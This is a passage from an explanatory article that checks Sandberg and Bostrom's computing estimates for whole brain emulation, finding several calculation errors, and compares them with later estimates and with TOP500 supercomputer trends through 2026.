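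To apply such equations to a whole neuron, modellers divide it into compartments. Each compartment must be short compared with the distance over which a voltage fades along the fibre. If it is a twentieth of that distance, the voltages in neighbouring compartments differ by about 5%. In typical fibres, compartments can then be 100 to 200 micrometres long, but a neuron with many branches needs compartments of ten micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments. That gives 10^4 compartments per neuron and 10^15 in the brain, the same as the number of connections at level 4.

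The increase in demand from level 4 to level 5 therefore comes entirely from the other two inputs. An ion channel opens in about 0.1 milliseconds, so the model needs 10^4 steps per second instead of 10^3. The operations rise from ten to 10^3, but the table gives these as operations "per ms per compartment" and not per time step. A millisecond contains ten steps, so the unit makes a tenfold difference:

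If per time step: 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s

If per millisecond: 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^3 = 10^21 FLOP/s

The published 10^22 matches the first version. Using the millisecond unit and multiplying by 10^16 state variables also gives 10^22, but this counts each compartment's computation ten times. The table lists ten state variables per compartment, and the published figure for computation is for a whole compartment.

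Izhikevich's count of operations supports the lower result. He found that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations take 120 operations for a step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 1,200 per millisecond. The 10^3 in the table is close to the number he found for a millisecond, so using it for every step overstates the demand about tenfold. With his figures, 10^15 compartments need 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The estimate of 10^22 for level 5 could still be reasonable. The basic Hodgkin-Huxley model has four equations and two kinds of channel, sodium and potassium, while level 5 allows ten state variables per compartment and includes ion concentrations and chemical modulation. A model with these additions might well need several times as many operations, but the published inputs do not include that assumption.

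### The Hodgkin-Huxley row

Sandberg and Bostrom's report also contains a much lower figure for almost the same model. An appendix collects other people's estimates of the brain's computing capacity and ends with an unattributed row that uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. It assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, and 1,200 operations for each compartment:

10^11 × 10^4 × 1,200 = 1.2 × 10^18

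The row gives this as 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, citing Izhikevich for the 1,200. But his 1,200 operations simulate one millisecond, so 1.2 × 10^18 is the number of operations needed for one millisecond of brain activity. A full second takes a thousand times as many, so the demand is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's own table of neuron models has the correct unit, "FLOPS/ms", in its column heading.

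Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, makes the conversion correctly and puts the Hodgkin-Huxley model at 1.2 million operations per second for each compartment. Multiplying this by 10^15 compartments again gives 1.2 × 10^21 operations per second. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, interprets Izhikevich the same way.

Collins also wrongly includes the spike rate when he estimates the demand for a fruit fly's brain. He multiplies its neurons by 1,000 synapses each, ten spikes per second, and 1.2 million operations per second, and gets 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But simulating a compartment takes 1.2 million operations per second however often spikes arrive. A fruit fly has 135,000 neurons, so with one compartment per synapse the demand is about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

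The memory figure in the Hodgkin-Huxley row is also wrong. Each compartment has four variables and ten parameters, each stored in one byte, so 10^15 compartments need 14 × 10^15 bytes, or 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The published figure is 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is too high by a factor of 10^11. That is the number of neurons, so Sandberg and Bostrom probably multiplied by it twice.

Taken at face value, the row implies that modelling the currents in every neuron takes about as much computation as the published figure for a much simpler spiking network. AI Impacts reproduces the appendix table but warns that it has not reviewed the estimates and that some do not look credible.

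The corrected figure still depends on the accuracy of Izhikevich's 1,200. He assumed a simple method of stepping the equations forward and only ten operations for each exponential function, and he counted only the current in the cell body. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) cite his paper for three statements that had been widely accepted for more than a decade, including that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is computationally prohibitive.

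Sandberg suggests that a model may not need the ion currents. If Izhikevich's 13 operations could replace the 1,200 in all 10^15 compartments, the demand would fall by about two powers of ten to 1.3 × 10^19, close to level 4. But Izhikevich designed his model to reproduce the spikes of a whole neuron. Somebody would have to show that such equations also work for a short piece of dendrite.

### The cell's chemistry

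Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, the small molecules that a cell makes and uses. Metabolites affect how a neuron responds over periods from less than a millisecond to weeks. The model now has 10^16 compartments, ten times as many as at level 5, and keeps track of 100 substances in each. That makes 10^18 concentrations:

10^18 concentrations × 10^3 operations × 10^4 steps per second = 10^25 FLOP/s

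The demand for level 6 is a thousand times higher than the published figure for level 5. Both calculations use the same number of operations per part and the same time steps, so the whole increase comes from the number of parts. Part of this increase is due to a change in what Sandberg and Bostrom count. At level 5 they allow 10^3 operations for a compartment with ten state variables, but at level 6 they allow 10^3 for each concentration. If they had counted state variables at level 5 too, the demand for that level would have been 10^23, and the chemistry would have added a factor of 100.

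The allowance of 10^3 operations for each concentration looks generous. Models of cell chemistry often use the law of mass action, which makes a reaction's speed proportional to the concentrations of the reacting substances. This takes a few multiplications per reaction, so 10^3 operations would cover hundreds of reactions for every substance. The assumption of 100 substances may be slightly low, since researchers have identified about 200 that are involved in changing the strength of synapses.

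Level 7 adds proteins and the activity of genes, for a total of 1,000 substances per compartment. This raises the demand tenfold, to 10^26. Again, the actual number of substances could be higher. One database lists about 3,000 human proteins connected with synapses, and Sandberg and Bostrom put the upper limit for proteins directly involved in signalling at around 35,000. With that many, the demand for level 7 would be 3.5 × 10^27, higher than the published figure for level 8.

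Level 8 distinguishes between the forms that each protein can take when it joins with others or picks up small chemical groups. The calculation allows ten forms per protein and gives a demand of 10^27. This is probably the least reliable number in the table, because the number of forms doubles with each site on a protein that can be on or off. Three such sites give eight forms, and ten give 1,024. If 1,000 forms were typical, the demand would be 10^29. Sandberg and Bostrom note that with so many forms, a model might have to store data for individual protein molecules.

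The fixed time step may make the published demand too high. At levels 6 to 8, the calculation updates every concentration 10^4 times per second, but gene activity changes over minutes or hours. Sandberg and Bostrom say that this part of a model could use longer steps. Updating a slow variable once a second would cut the computation it needs by a factor of 10,000, so a carefully written program might need much less than the published demand, depending on how many of the variables are slow.

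These figures estimate the computation needed to emulate the brain, which can be far more than the brain itself performs. The brain's energy use limits how much it can compute, because under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat that depends on the temperature. Sandberg divides the brain's 20 watts by this minimum and concludes that it can perform at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. The value he uses for the minimum, 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, is less than half of what Landauer's formula gives at body temperature, so the limit should be about 7 × 10^21. The demand for level 6 is more than a thousand times this corrected limit, because a digital computer needs many arithmetic steps to simulate each chemical reaction, while the brain undergoes the reactions without calculating them.

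### Single molecules

Level 9 adds the location of protein complexes inside the cell. The number of states per protein rises from ten to 100, which multiplies the demand by ten, and the time step shrinks from 0.1 milliseconds to one microsecond, which multiplies it by 100. Together these changes raise the demand from 10^27 to 10^30. Sandberg and Bostrom say a model that follows individual ion channels and enzymes needs steps ten to 1,000 times shorter than 0.1 milliseconds, and one microsecond is in the middle of that range.

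Level 10 replaces the amounts of each substance with separate molecules, each of which has a position and a velocity. The count of 10^25 is easy to check, since the brain is mostly water. A 1,500-gram brain that is three-quarters water contains about 4 × 10^25 water molecules, so 10^25 is somewhat low but of the right order. Each time step lasts one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second:

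10^25 molecules × 10^3 operations × 10^15 steps per second = 10^43 FLOP/s

The demand for level 10 is 10^13 times the demand for level 9, which accounts for the large empty gap near the top of the chart. Four of those thirteen powers of ten come from the larger number of parts and nine from the shorter time step. From level 3 to level 10, the demand rises by 28 powers of ten. The number of parts contributes twelve of them, the operations per part three, and the time steps thirteen.

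### Memory

An emulation also has to store the state of every part. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate the storage needed by multiplying the number of parts by the bytes each one needs, and here their multiplication is all correct. Level 3 needs 50 terabytes, level 4 needs 8,000 and level 5 needs 10,000. The requirement then rises to a million terabytes at level 6, a billion at level 9 and 3.1 × 10^14 at level 10.

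Memory requirements rise much more slowly from level to level than computing demand because they do not depend on the time step. Level 5 needs only a quarter more memory than level 4, although its published computing demand is 10,000 times higher. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore consider processing speed a more serious problem than memory for an emulation that runs in real time. The brain would have to be scanned first, and they estimate that a complete three-dimensional electron microscope image would fill a billion terabytes even after compression, 100,000 times the storage for the level 5 model.

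The storage figures are rough too. The Level 4 estimate uses four bytes to record which neuron a connection leads to, but four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, and the model has 100 billion. A fifth byte would fix this and raise the total from 8,000 to 9,000 terabytes, which makes no difference at this level of precision.

### How reliable the inputs are

Sandberg and Bostrom call their counts "merely order of magnitude estimates" and "quite debatable". They did not think greater precision was necessary, because they estimated that a tenfold increase in complexity delays an emulation by only about five years. That reasoning works for a tenfold error at level 4 or level 5, but less well for the comparison between those levels, because the two errors go in opposite directions. The published demands are 10^18 and 10^22, a ratio of 10,000. If the connections at level 4 take ten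 operations each and the 10^3 operations at level 5 are per millisecond, the demands are 10^19 and 10^21, and the ratio is only 100. Simulating the currents inside neurons would then take much less computation, relative to simulating their spikes, than the chart suggests.

Sandberg and Bostrom make a larger mistake outside the tables. They consider dividing the brain into small cubes instead of compartments, in case the chemistry of the space between cells matters, and give a total of 1.4 × 10^18 cubes ten micrometres wide. Their formula divides the brain's volume of 1.4 × 10^-3 cubic metres by the volume of one cube, 10^-15 cubic metres, which gives 1.4 × 10^12. The published number is a million times too high, but none of the demands depends on it.

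Other writers have mostly repeated the demands without checking them. AI Impacts does so for levels 4 to 6, and Carlsmith cites the figures for levels 8 and 10 as rough estimates. In his 2016 paper, Sandberg recalls choosing a wide range, 10^22 to 10^25, in an earlier post "just to be on the safe side".

The demands also leave out the body and surroundings that an emulated brain would need to sense and act. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the body's muscles in detail would take around 10^14 FLOP/s, and that a virtual environment convincing to all the senses would take several times that. They describe this as a tiny fraction of the computation for the brain, which is true from level 4 onwards. At level 3, however, the brain needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, so the body and its surroundings could take nearly as much.

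## Which level of detail a working emulation would need

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computation needed rise by 28 powers of ten between level 3 and level 10, so the choice of level matters far more than a tenfold error in one calculation. Nobody knows which level would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is at least one level between atoms and the whole brain at which a model can omit everything smaller and still work as the brain does. Such a level exists only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that a model can summarise small-scale events without changing what happens at a larger scale.

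### Lasers, turbulence and brains

Scale separation can arise when the small events are many times smaller, faster or weaker than the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which a vast number of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. A simulation can predict how the patterns of light grow and fade without following any of the atoms. Computers have scale separation too. Their logic operations depend on electric currents, but a program can emulate an old computer by tracking only its bits.

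Turbulence in a fluid lacks scale separation because eddies of every size affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that predicting the large-scale flow therefore requires simulating the small scale too. Engineers can estimate averages, such as the drag on an aircraft, by using approximate rules for the small eddies, but they can't use those rules to follow one particular flow for long.

Suppose that in the brain, as in turbulence, small-scale events affect large-scale ones, so that what happens next depends on the movements of individual proteins as well as on spikes and synapses. A model that tracked only spikes and synapses could then represent two brains as being in the same state even though they would go on to do different things. The model might still produce realistic activity, but it would not be an emulation, because it would leave out some of the causes. Adding the proteins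 would help only if nothing smaller mattered. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore say that whole brain emulation would be shown to be infeasible by proof that there is no cut-off, meaning no scale below which details stop mattering. They consider the atomic scale a likely cut-off, but the published estimate for a model of every molecule is already 10^43 FLOP/s.

They suggest two more practical cut-offs. A model might use a few variables to summarise the chemistry of each synapse, or it might track the concentration of each substance instead of its separate molecules. They consider a cut-off at small columns of neurons less likely. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht reported that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. A model that keeps only the average activity of a thousand neurons would probably miss such an effect.

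The level of detail needed may also differ between parts of the brain, and the parts that need the most detail would then account for most of the computation. If 99% of the brain needed only level 4 and the other 1% needed level 6, the emulation would need about 10^23 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the 1%.

Even if an emulation could ignore everything below some level of detail, that level could be hard to find. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a chip whose logic is fully known. They could observe and alter every part of it. They found interesting structure in the data but could not work out how the chip organises its processing. Neuroscientists have much less access to a brain, and they have no known design to check their conclusions against.

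### What the workshop participants thought

Sandberg and Bostrom report that an informal poll of participants in the 2007 workshop found a consensus that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The published estimates of the computation these levels require are 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s respectively. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9, the states and positions of protein complexes, might be necessary at least at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5.

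The first emulation might need more detail than later ones because its builders would not yet know what they could safely leave out. If so, an estimate of when supercomputers will be powerful enough to run the first emulation should assume a higher computing requirement than an estimate for the first efficient one.

John Fiala, who had introduced the hierarchy of levels, considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another. He thought level 6 or finer was probably necessary to include everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computation. Other participants put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5.

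The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap names thirteen participants, including an economist and several philosophers, and doesn't say how many voted for the consensus. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects, and people who thought emulation was hopeless would have had little reason to attend. But even these sympathetic experts gave answers that differed by seven orders of magnitude.

### How complicated is one neuron?

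The simplest spiking models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Real dendrites have their own ion channels and can produce local spikes, so several inputs that arrive together on one branch may have a different effect from the same inputs spread across the cell. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five times as often as the cell body during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Because spikes use a lot of energy, the dendritic spikes probably do something useful.

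David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how hard it is to imitate a neuron with such dendrites. They sent random spikes to the synapses of an existing, detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the cortex with long dendrites. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output from the same spikes. These networks consist of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear rule.

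Predicting the neuron's output accurately to the millisecond took a network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide. The network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the cell body and scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then removed the effect of NMDA receptors, which let current through only when a neurotransmitter arrives and the membrane voltage is already raised. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was then enough, so most of the difficulty came from these receptors.

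Carlsmith works out how much computation the seven-layer network takes. For each millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, and the other six layers repeat the process with 128 inputs each:

1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 9.2 million multiplications, each followed by an addition

The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for 10^11 neurons. The inputs for level 5 imply 10^10 or 10^11 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on whether the operations are per millisecond or per time step. The network's figure falls between these two, so the experiment supports a demand close to that of level 5 but gives no evidence for a higher one.

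Even 2 × 10^21 may be too high. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a smaller network might do the same job, and released their data so that others could look for one. Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. More than half of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few inputs.

Carlsmith adds that a neuron can be hard to predict without performing sophisticated computation, just as a hurricane may take a supercomputer to predict but can't be used in place of one. This is a good reason not to count all of a neuron's complexity towards the brain's performance on tasks. The argument is weaker for emulation, which aims to reproduce the neuron's behaviour whether or not it is useful.

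### Predicting the spikes of real cells

Experiments on living cells have given simpler models some support. Richard Naud and colleagues (2014) also studied layer 5 pyramidal cells, but used real ones in tissue outside the body. They injected fluctuating currents into the cell body and the main dendrite, then tried to predict the resulting spikes with a model of only two compartments, each with two equations and a few parameters.

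The model's spikes coincided with the cell's 50% of the time. A real neuron that receives the same current twice does not fire in exactly the same way both times, and after adjusting for this, the researchers put the model's score at 72%. The adjustment implies that the cell's own spikes coincided from one trial to the next only about 70% of the time. About 30 of the 50 percentage points by which the model fell short were therefore variation that no model could have predicted from the current alone.

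This doesn't contradict the result with the seven-layer network, because a current injected at two places bypasses the synapses and most of the thin branches, where the NMDA receptors have their effect. Carlsmith notes that nobody can yet record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. Until somebody can, experimenters cannot show how well a simple model performs on the inputs a neuron receives in a working brain.

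The level of detail needed also depends on how accurate the prediction has to be. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues predicted the average firing rate of a detailed model neuron, ignoring the timing of individual spikes. A two-layer network, with dendritic branches as its first layer, explained 94% of the variation in firing rate, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. If the brain mostly uses firing rates, models of this size may be good enough. Carlsmith guesses that rates are sufficient in many contexts but not all. Sandberg and Bostrom are more cautious, because some kinds of visual recognition happen too quickly for a neuron to average its spikes over time.

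There is also a theoretical argument that dendrites add little computation. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, pointed out that dendrites form a branching tree, so the number of places where inputs combine nonlinearly cannot exceed the number of inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. If applying a nonlinear rule takes ten operations, adding the inputs and applying the rule once takes 1,010. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own rule, takes 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises only about elevenfold.

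The argument assumes that the program processes every input at every time step. A program that calculates a synapse only when a spike arrives does far less computation for synapses, but it may still have to update the dendritic branches at every step. Carlsmith warns that 100 or 1,000 branches could then raise the total by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

### Neuromodulators and glial cells

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and they affect mood, learning and perception. Researchers knew of more than 200 in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom rate it "very likely" that an emulation would have to include even those still undiscovered. But they expect only minor problems in adding newly discovered ones to a model, since these would resemble the known ones.

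The chemicals that spread between cells would add little to the computation. Simulations suggest that dopamine from a single release is detectable up to 20 micrometres away and halves in about 100 milliseconds. A model could follow signals of this kind in cubes ten micrometres wide, updated 100 times a second. The brain contains 1.4 × 10^12 such cubes, so for 200 substances, with the roadmap's allowance of 10^3 operations each:

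1.4 × 10^12 × 200 × 10^3 × 10^2 = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s

That is less than 3% of even the lower level 5 figure of 10^21. More computation would be needed wherever tightly packed cells obstruct the chemicals and require a finer grid. The calculation also leaves out the reactions that neuromodulators set off inside neurons, which belong to level 6 and take much more computation to simulate.

Measuring neuromodulators may be harder than computing their effects. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's progress since the 2008 roadmap, reports that genetically encoded sensors cover only a small fraction of the brain's hundreds of neuromodulatory signals and that most brain models still leave neuromodulation out.

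Glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons, support and insulate them and can also release neurotransmitters that excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom call it "possible" that an emulation would need glia and estimate that including them would increase storage at least tenfold. The computation would grow much less because calcium signals in glia take seconds. If glia required ten times as many compartments as neurons but only ten updates a second instead of 10,000, they would add 1% to the computation needed for level 5.

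Quantum effects are the level of detail an emulation is least likely to need. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that quantum superpositions in the brain break down within 10^-13 seconds, about ten billion times faster than neural activity. They rate quantum computation in the brain "very unlikely".

Some slow processes matter only if the emulation has to run for a long time. New neurons take more than a week to develop, so a model meant to run for a few days could ignore them. But Sandberg and Bostrom expect that without changes in synapses, the emulated mind would be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories. They think a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of the known effects, but they do not know whether a model must also follow the underlying chemical reactions.

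### Noise and redundancy

The brain works despite a lot of noise, which suggests that it doesn't depend on very fine detail. When a spike reaches a release site at a synapse, the chance that the site releases any neurotransmitter ranges from less than 10% to more than 90%. A model can store this probability and use a random number generator to decide whether each spike causes a release, without simulating the molecules that cause the variation.

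Noise also limits the precision a model needs. The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that a neuron's voltage carries six or seven bits of information, enough to distinguish about 100 values. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate for modelling the effect of a spike at a synapse. The TOP500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower on most hardware, so using its figures to estimate when supercomputers could emulate a brain may give too late a date for simple models. Low precision is riskier for detailed models because rounding errors can build up when a computer solves their equations step by step.

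When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike out of millions in a large simulated network, the whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. Real brains constantly undergo disturbances of this size and keep working, so an emulation shouldn't need to reproduce the exact timing of every spike, although it may still need to represent every neuron.

An error smaller than the noise is harmless only if it is also random. If a simplified learning rule strengthens synapses slightly too much every time, the errors will add up, and after months the emulation could differ from anything the original brain might have become. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, considers it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness of its synapses in complex ways. If it does, modeling that randomness with a fixed probability would not be enough.

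Redundancy is another reason to think that simple models might work. Many of the chemicals that change the strength of synapses may do the same few basic jobs in parallel. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues found similar redundancy when they modeled a circuit from the crustacean stomach that produces a regular rhythm. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model with different cell properties and synapse strengths, and very different combinations produced nearly the same rhythm.

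The crustacean result shows that modellers may not need to measure every property exactly. It is weaker evidence that a coarser level of detail would be enough, since the models still included ion currents. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological mechanisms also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most computational models do not reproduce.

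### Later estimates and what they measure

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computation would match the brain's performance on tasks. The mechanistic method adds up the computation for the signals between cells. The functional method scales up from programs that do the work of one part of the brain, as Moravec and Kurzweil did. The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption and Landauer's principle to find an upper bound, as Sandberg did in 2016. The communication method starts from how much information the brain moves.

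He relies mainly on the mechanistic method. It rests on its own form of scale separation, namely that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimates that each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average. These rates are low because spikes use so much energy. He allows between one and 100 operations for each spike at each synapse:

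Low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

High: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

He then estimates the computation needed to model when each neuron fires. The simplest rule, applied 100 times a second, takes 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Izhikevich's model takes about 10^15, and a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment per neuron takes about 10^17. He considers the last of these more than enough to match task performance. Most of the learning rules he reviews would multiply the computation needed for a fixed network by only a small factor.

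Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausible. His median is about 10^15 for one type of brain model, and he gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's performance requires more than 10^21. These probabilities are his own judgements. He found that experts often had different defaults, with some assuming that simple models work until somebody shows otherwise and others assuming that the biological detail matters.

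His range is far below most of the demands that the workshop favoured, partly because his target was a system that performs tasks as well as a typical brain, and such a system does not need any particular person's memories. He also counts a synapse's operations only when a spike arrives, which by itself can lower the demand for level 4 about 900-fold.

The AI Impacts collection (2015, last updated in 2019) has estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. They don't all measure the same thing, so the range is a poor measure of the uncertainty in any one quantity. Robert Freitas's 1996 estimate is at the low end. He divided the 10^14 bits per second passing through synapses into 64-bit words, which gives about 10^12 words per second. At the high end, Sandberg and Bostrom cite 10^28 FLOP/s from Jack Tuszynski, who assumed that microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape, also compute.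 Carlsmith attributes 10^21 to the same 2006 source, so the 10^28 figure needs particular caution.

The collection also includes an estimate by Eric Drexler, who compared AI systems for tasks such as image recognition, speech recognition and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work. He concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is less than 10^15 FLOP/s. Like Kurzweil's lower figure, this is an estimate for functional equivalence.

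AI Impacts based its estimate on communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a network that a computer can follow each second. The brain's estimated rate is 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 × 10^9 TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But this ratio, like Moravec's ratio of memory to speed, reflects how engineers build computers, and there is no particular reason for a brain to share it.

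Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the 2008 roadmap's distinction between emulation and simulation, but their computing estimates are for fairly simple models. They estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron, based on models with one or five compartments per neuron. The whole mouse brain then needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. At the same rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or more if human neurons need more computation because they have more synapses.

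These figures are far below level 5 mainly because the models have fewer compartments. Four million FLOP/s for five compartments is 0.8 million each, close to the 1.2 million that Izhikevich's count implies for a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, but the roadmap uses 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. The estimate is also too low for an emulation by the report's own standards. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation, and the emulation end requires a time resolution of a microsecond or finer. At a million steps per second, even 4 million FLOP/s would allow only four operations per neuron per step.

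| Source | Human brain (FLOP/s) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, levels 4 to 6 | 10^18 to 10^25 | Emulation at the levels the workshop favoured |
| Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | Matching the brain's performance on tasks |
| Drexler | Below 10^15 | Matching performance, judged from a few tasks |
| AI Impacts, from TEPS | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | A computer that communicates as much as the brain |
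| Zanichelli and colleagues, scaled up from the mouse | 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | A simulation with one or five compartments per neuron |

### Testing the question on small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They propose studying the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, collecting detailed data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual animals. Researchers could then see which details a model needs to predict how an animal's brain responds when they disturb it.

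The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986. But Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm with simulated bodies could reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain had predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. Simplified models can therefore explain some behaviour, but reproducing an individual's memories is a much harder test.

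Computing power is probably not what limits the worm models. Even at 10^11 FLOP/s per neuron, the higher figure for level 5, the worm's 302 neurons would need only 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about half the peak single-precision speed of an RTX 5080. The map of connections doesn't show how the worm's neurons and synapses behave, and Larson's team and others lack measurements of that behavior.

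## The fastest TOP500 machine from 1993 to 2026

Emulating a human brain at the levels of detail the Oxford workshop favoured would need at least 10^18 FLOP/s, a speed that only a few supercomputers on the TOP500 exceed. The speed of the fastest machine on the list has grown by a factor of about 37 million since 1993, but it has only doubled since June 2022.

### How a machine gets its score

The TOP500 began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the organisers compiled a second list for an American conference later that year, saw how useful the comparison was, and made the ranking a regular publication. Owners run the HPL benchmark on their own machines and submit the results. Participation is voluntary, and for this reason *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes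 the list as unreliable for analysing trends in AI computing.

HPL gives the computer n linear equations with n unknowns. The program eliminates the unknowns one after another until it can solve for the last, then works backwards to find the rest. This takes about two-thirds of n^3 additions and multiplications, so the score is:

speed = (2/3 × n^3) / time

With ten million unknowns, the equations have 10^14 coefficients, which fill 800 terabytes of memory at 64 bits each. Solving them takes 6.7 × 10^20 operations, or about five minutes at the speed of LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026. A machine's owners can choose the number of unknowns, and usually make it nearly as large as memory allows because a bigger problem keeps the processors busier.

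No machine reaches its theoretical peak. LineShine achieves 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 80% of its peak. By the figures in TOP500 (2025), El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reaches 64%, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, reaches 51%. HPL is still a favourable test, because it does a lot of arithmetic for every number it fetches from memory. Scores are about a hundred times lower on HPCG, a companion benchmark with more memory traffic.

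A score can also rise without a new machine. El Capitan scored 1.742 × 10^18 FLOP/s in June 2025 (insideHPC's *TOP500*, 2025) and 1.809 × 10^18 five months later. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has risen from 1.102 × 10^18 in June 2022 to 1.353 × 10^18. That 23% improvement is slightly larger than LineShine's lead over El Capitan, so small differences at the top of the list are weak evidence of progress in computing.

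### The record-holders

The table lists eight machines that held first place, with the doubling time since the machine in the row above.

| Machine | Country | List | HPL speed (FLOP/s) | Doubling time since previous row (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | United States | June 1993 | 5.97 × 10^10 | |
| ASCI Red | United States | June 1997 | 1.07 × 10^12 | 0.96 |
| Earth Simulator | Japan | June 2002 | 3.59 × 10^13 | 0.99 |
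| Roadrunner | United States | June 2008 | 1.026 × 10^15 | 1.24 |
| K computer | Japan | November 2011 | 1.05 × 10^16 | 1.02 |
| Frontier | United States | June 2022 | 1.102 × 10^18 | 1.58 |
| El Capitan | United States | November 2024 | 1.742 × 10^18 | 3.7 |
| LineShine | China | June 2026 | 2.198 × 10^18 | 4.7 |

Single rows depend on when a particular machine happened to arrive, so longer periods are more informative. From CM-5 to Roadrunner, the record grew by a factor of 17,200. That is 14.1 doublings in 15 years, or one every 1.07 years.

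| Period | Growth | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2008 | 17,200 times | 1.07 | 92% |
| June 2008 to June 2022 | 1,070 times | 1.4 | 65% |
| June 2022 to June 2026 | 2 times | 4.0 | 19% |
| June 1993 to June 2026 | 37 million times | 1.3 | 70% |

Growth has slowed, so the average doubling time over the whole series, 1.3 years, is too long for the first fifteen years and far too short for the last four. No machine has passed LineShine since June 2026, so extending the third period to November lengthens that period's doubling time to 4.4 years.

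The chart's trendline fits the records up to June 2022 but not the later ones. November 2026 is 33.5 years after the start of the line, if each list counts as half a year, so:

8.7 × 10^10 × 2^(33.5/1.2) = 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

LineShine runs at a tenth of that speed. The line was already 49% too high when Frontier debuted, and over the next four and a half years it rose more than thirteenfold while the record doubled. The line reached LineShine's speed around the end of 2022, so the record is now about four years behind the line.

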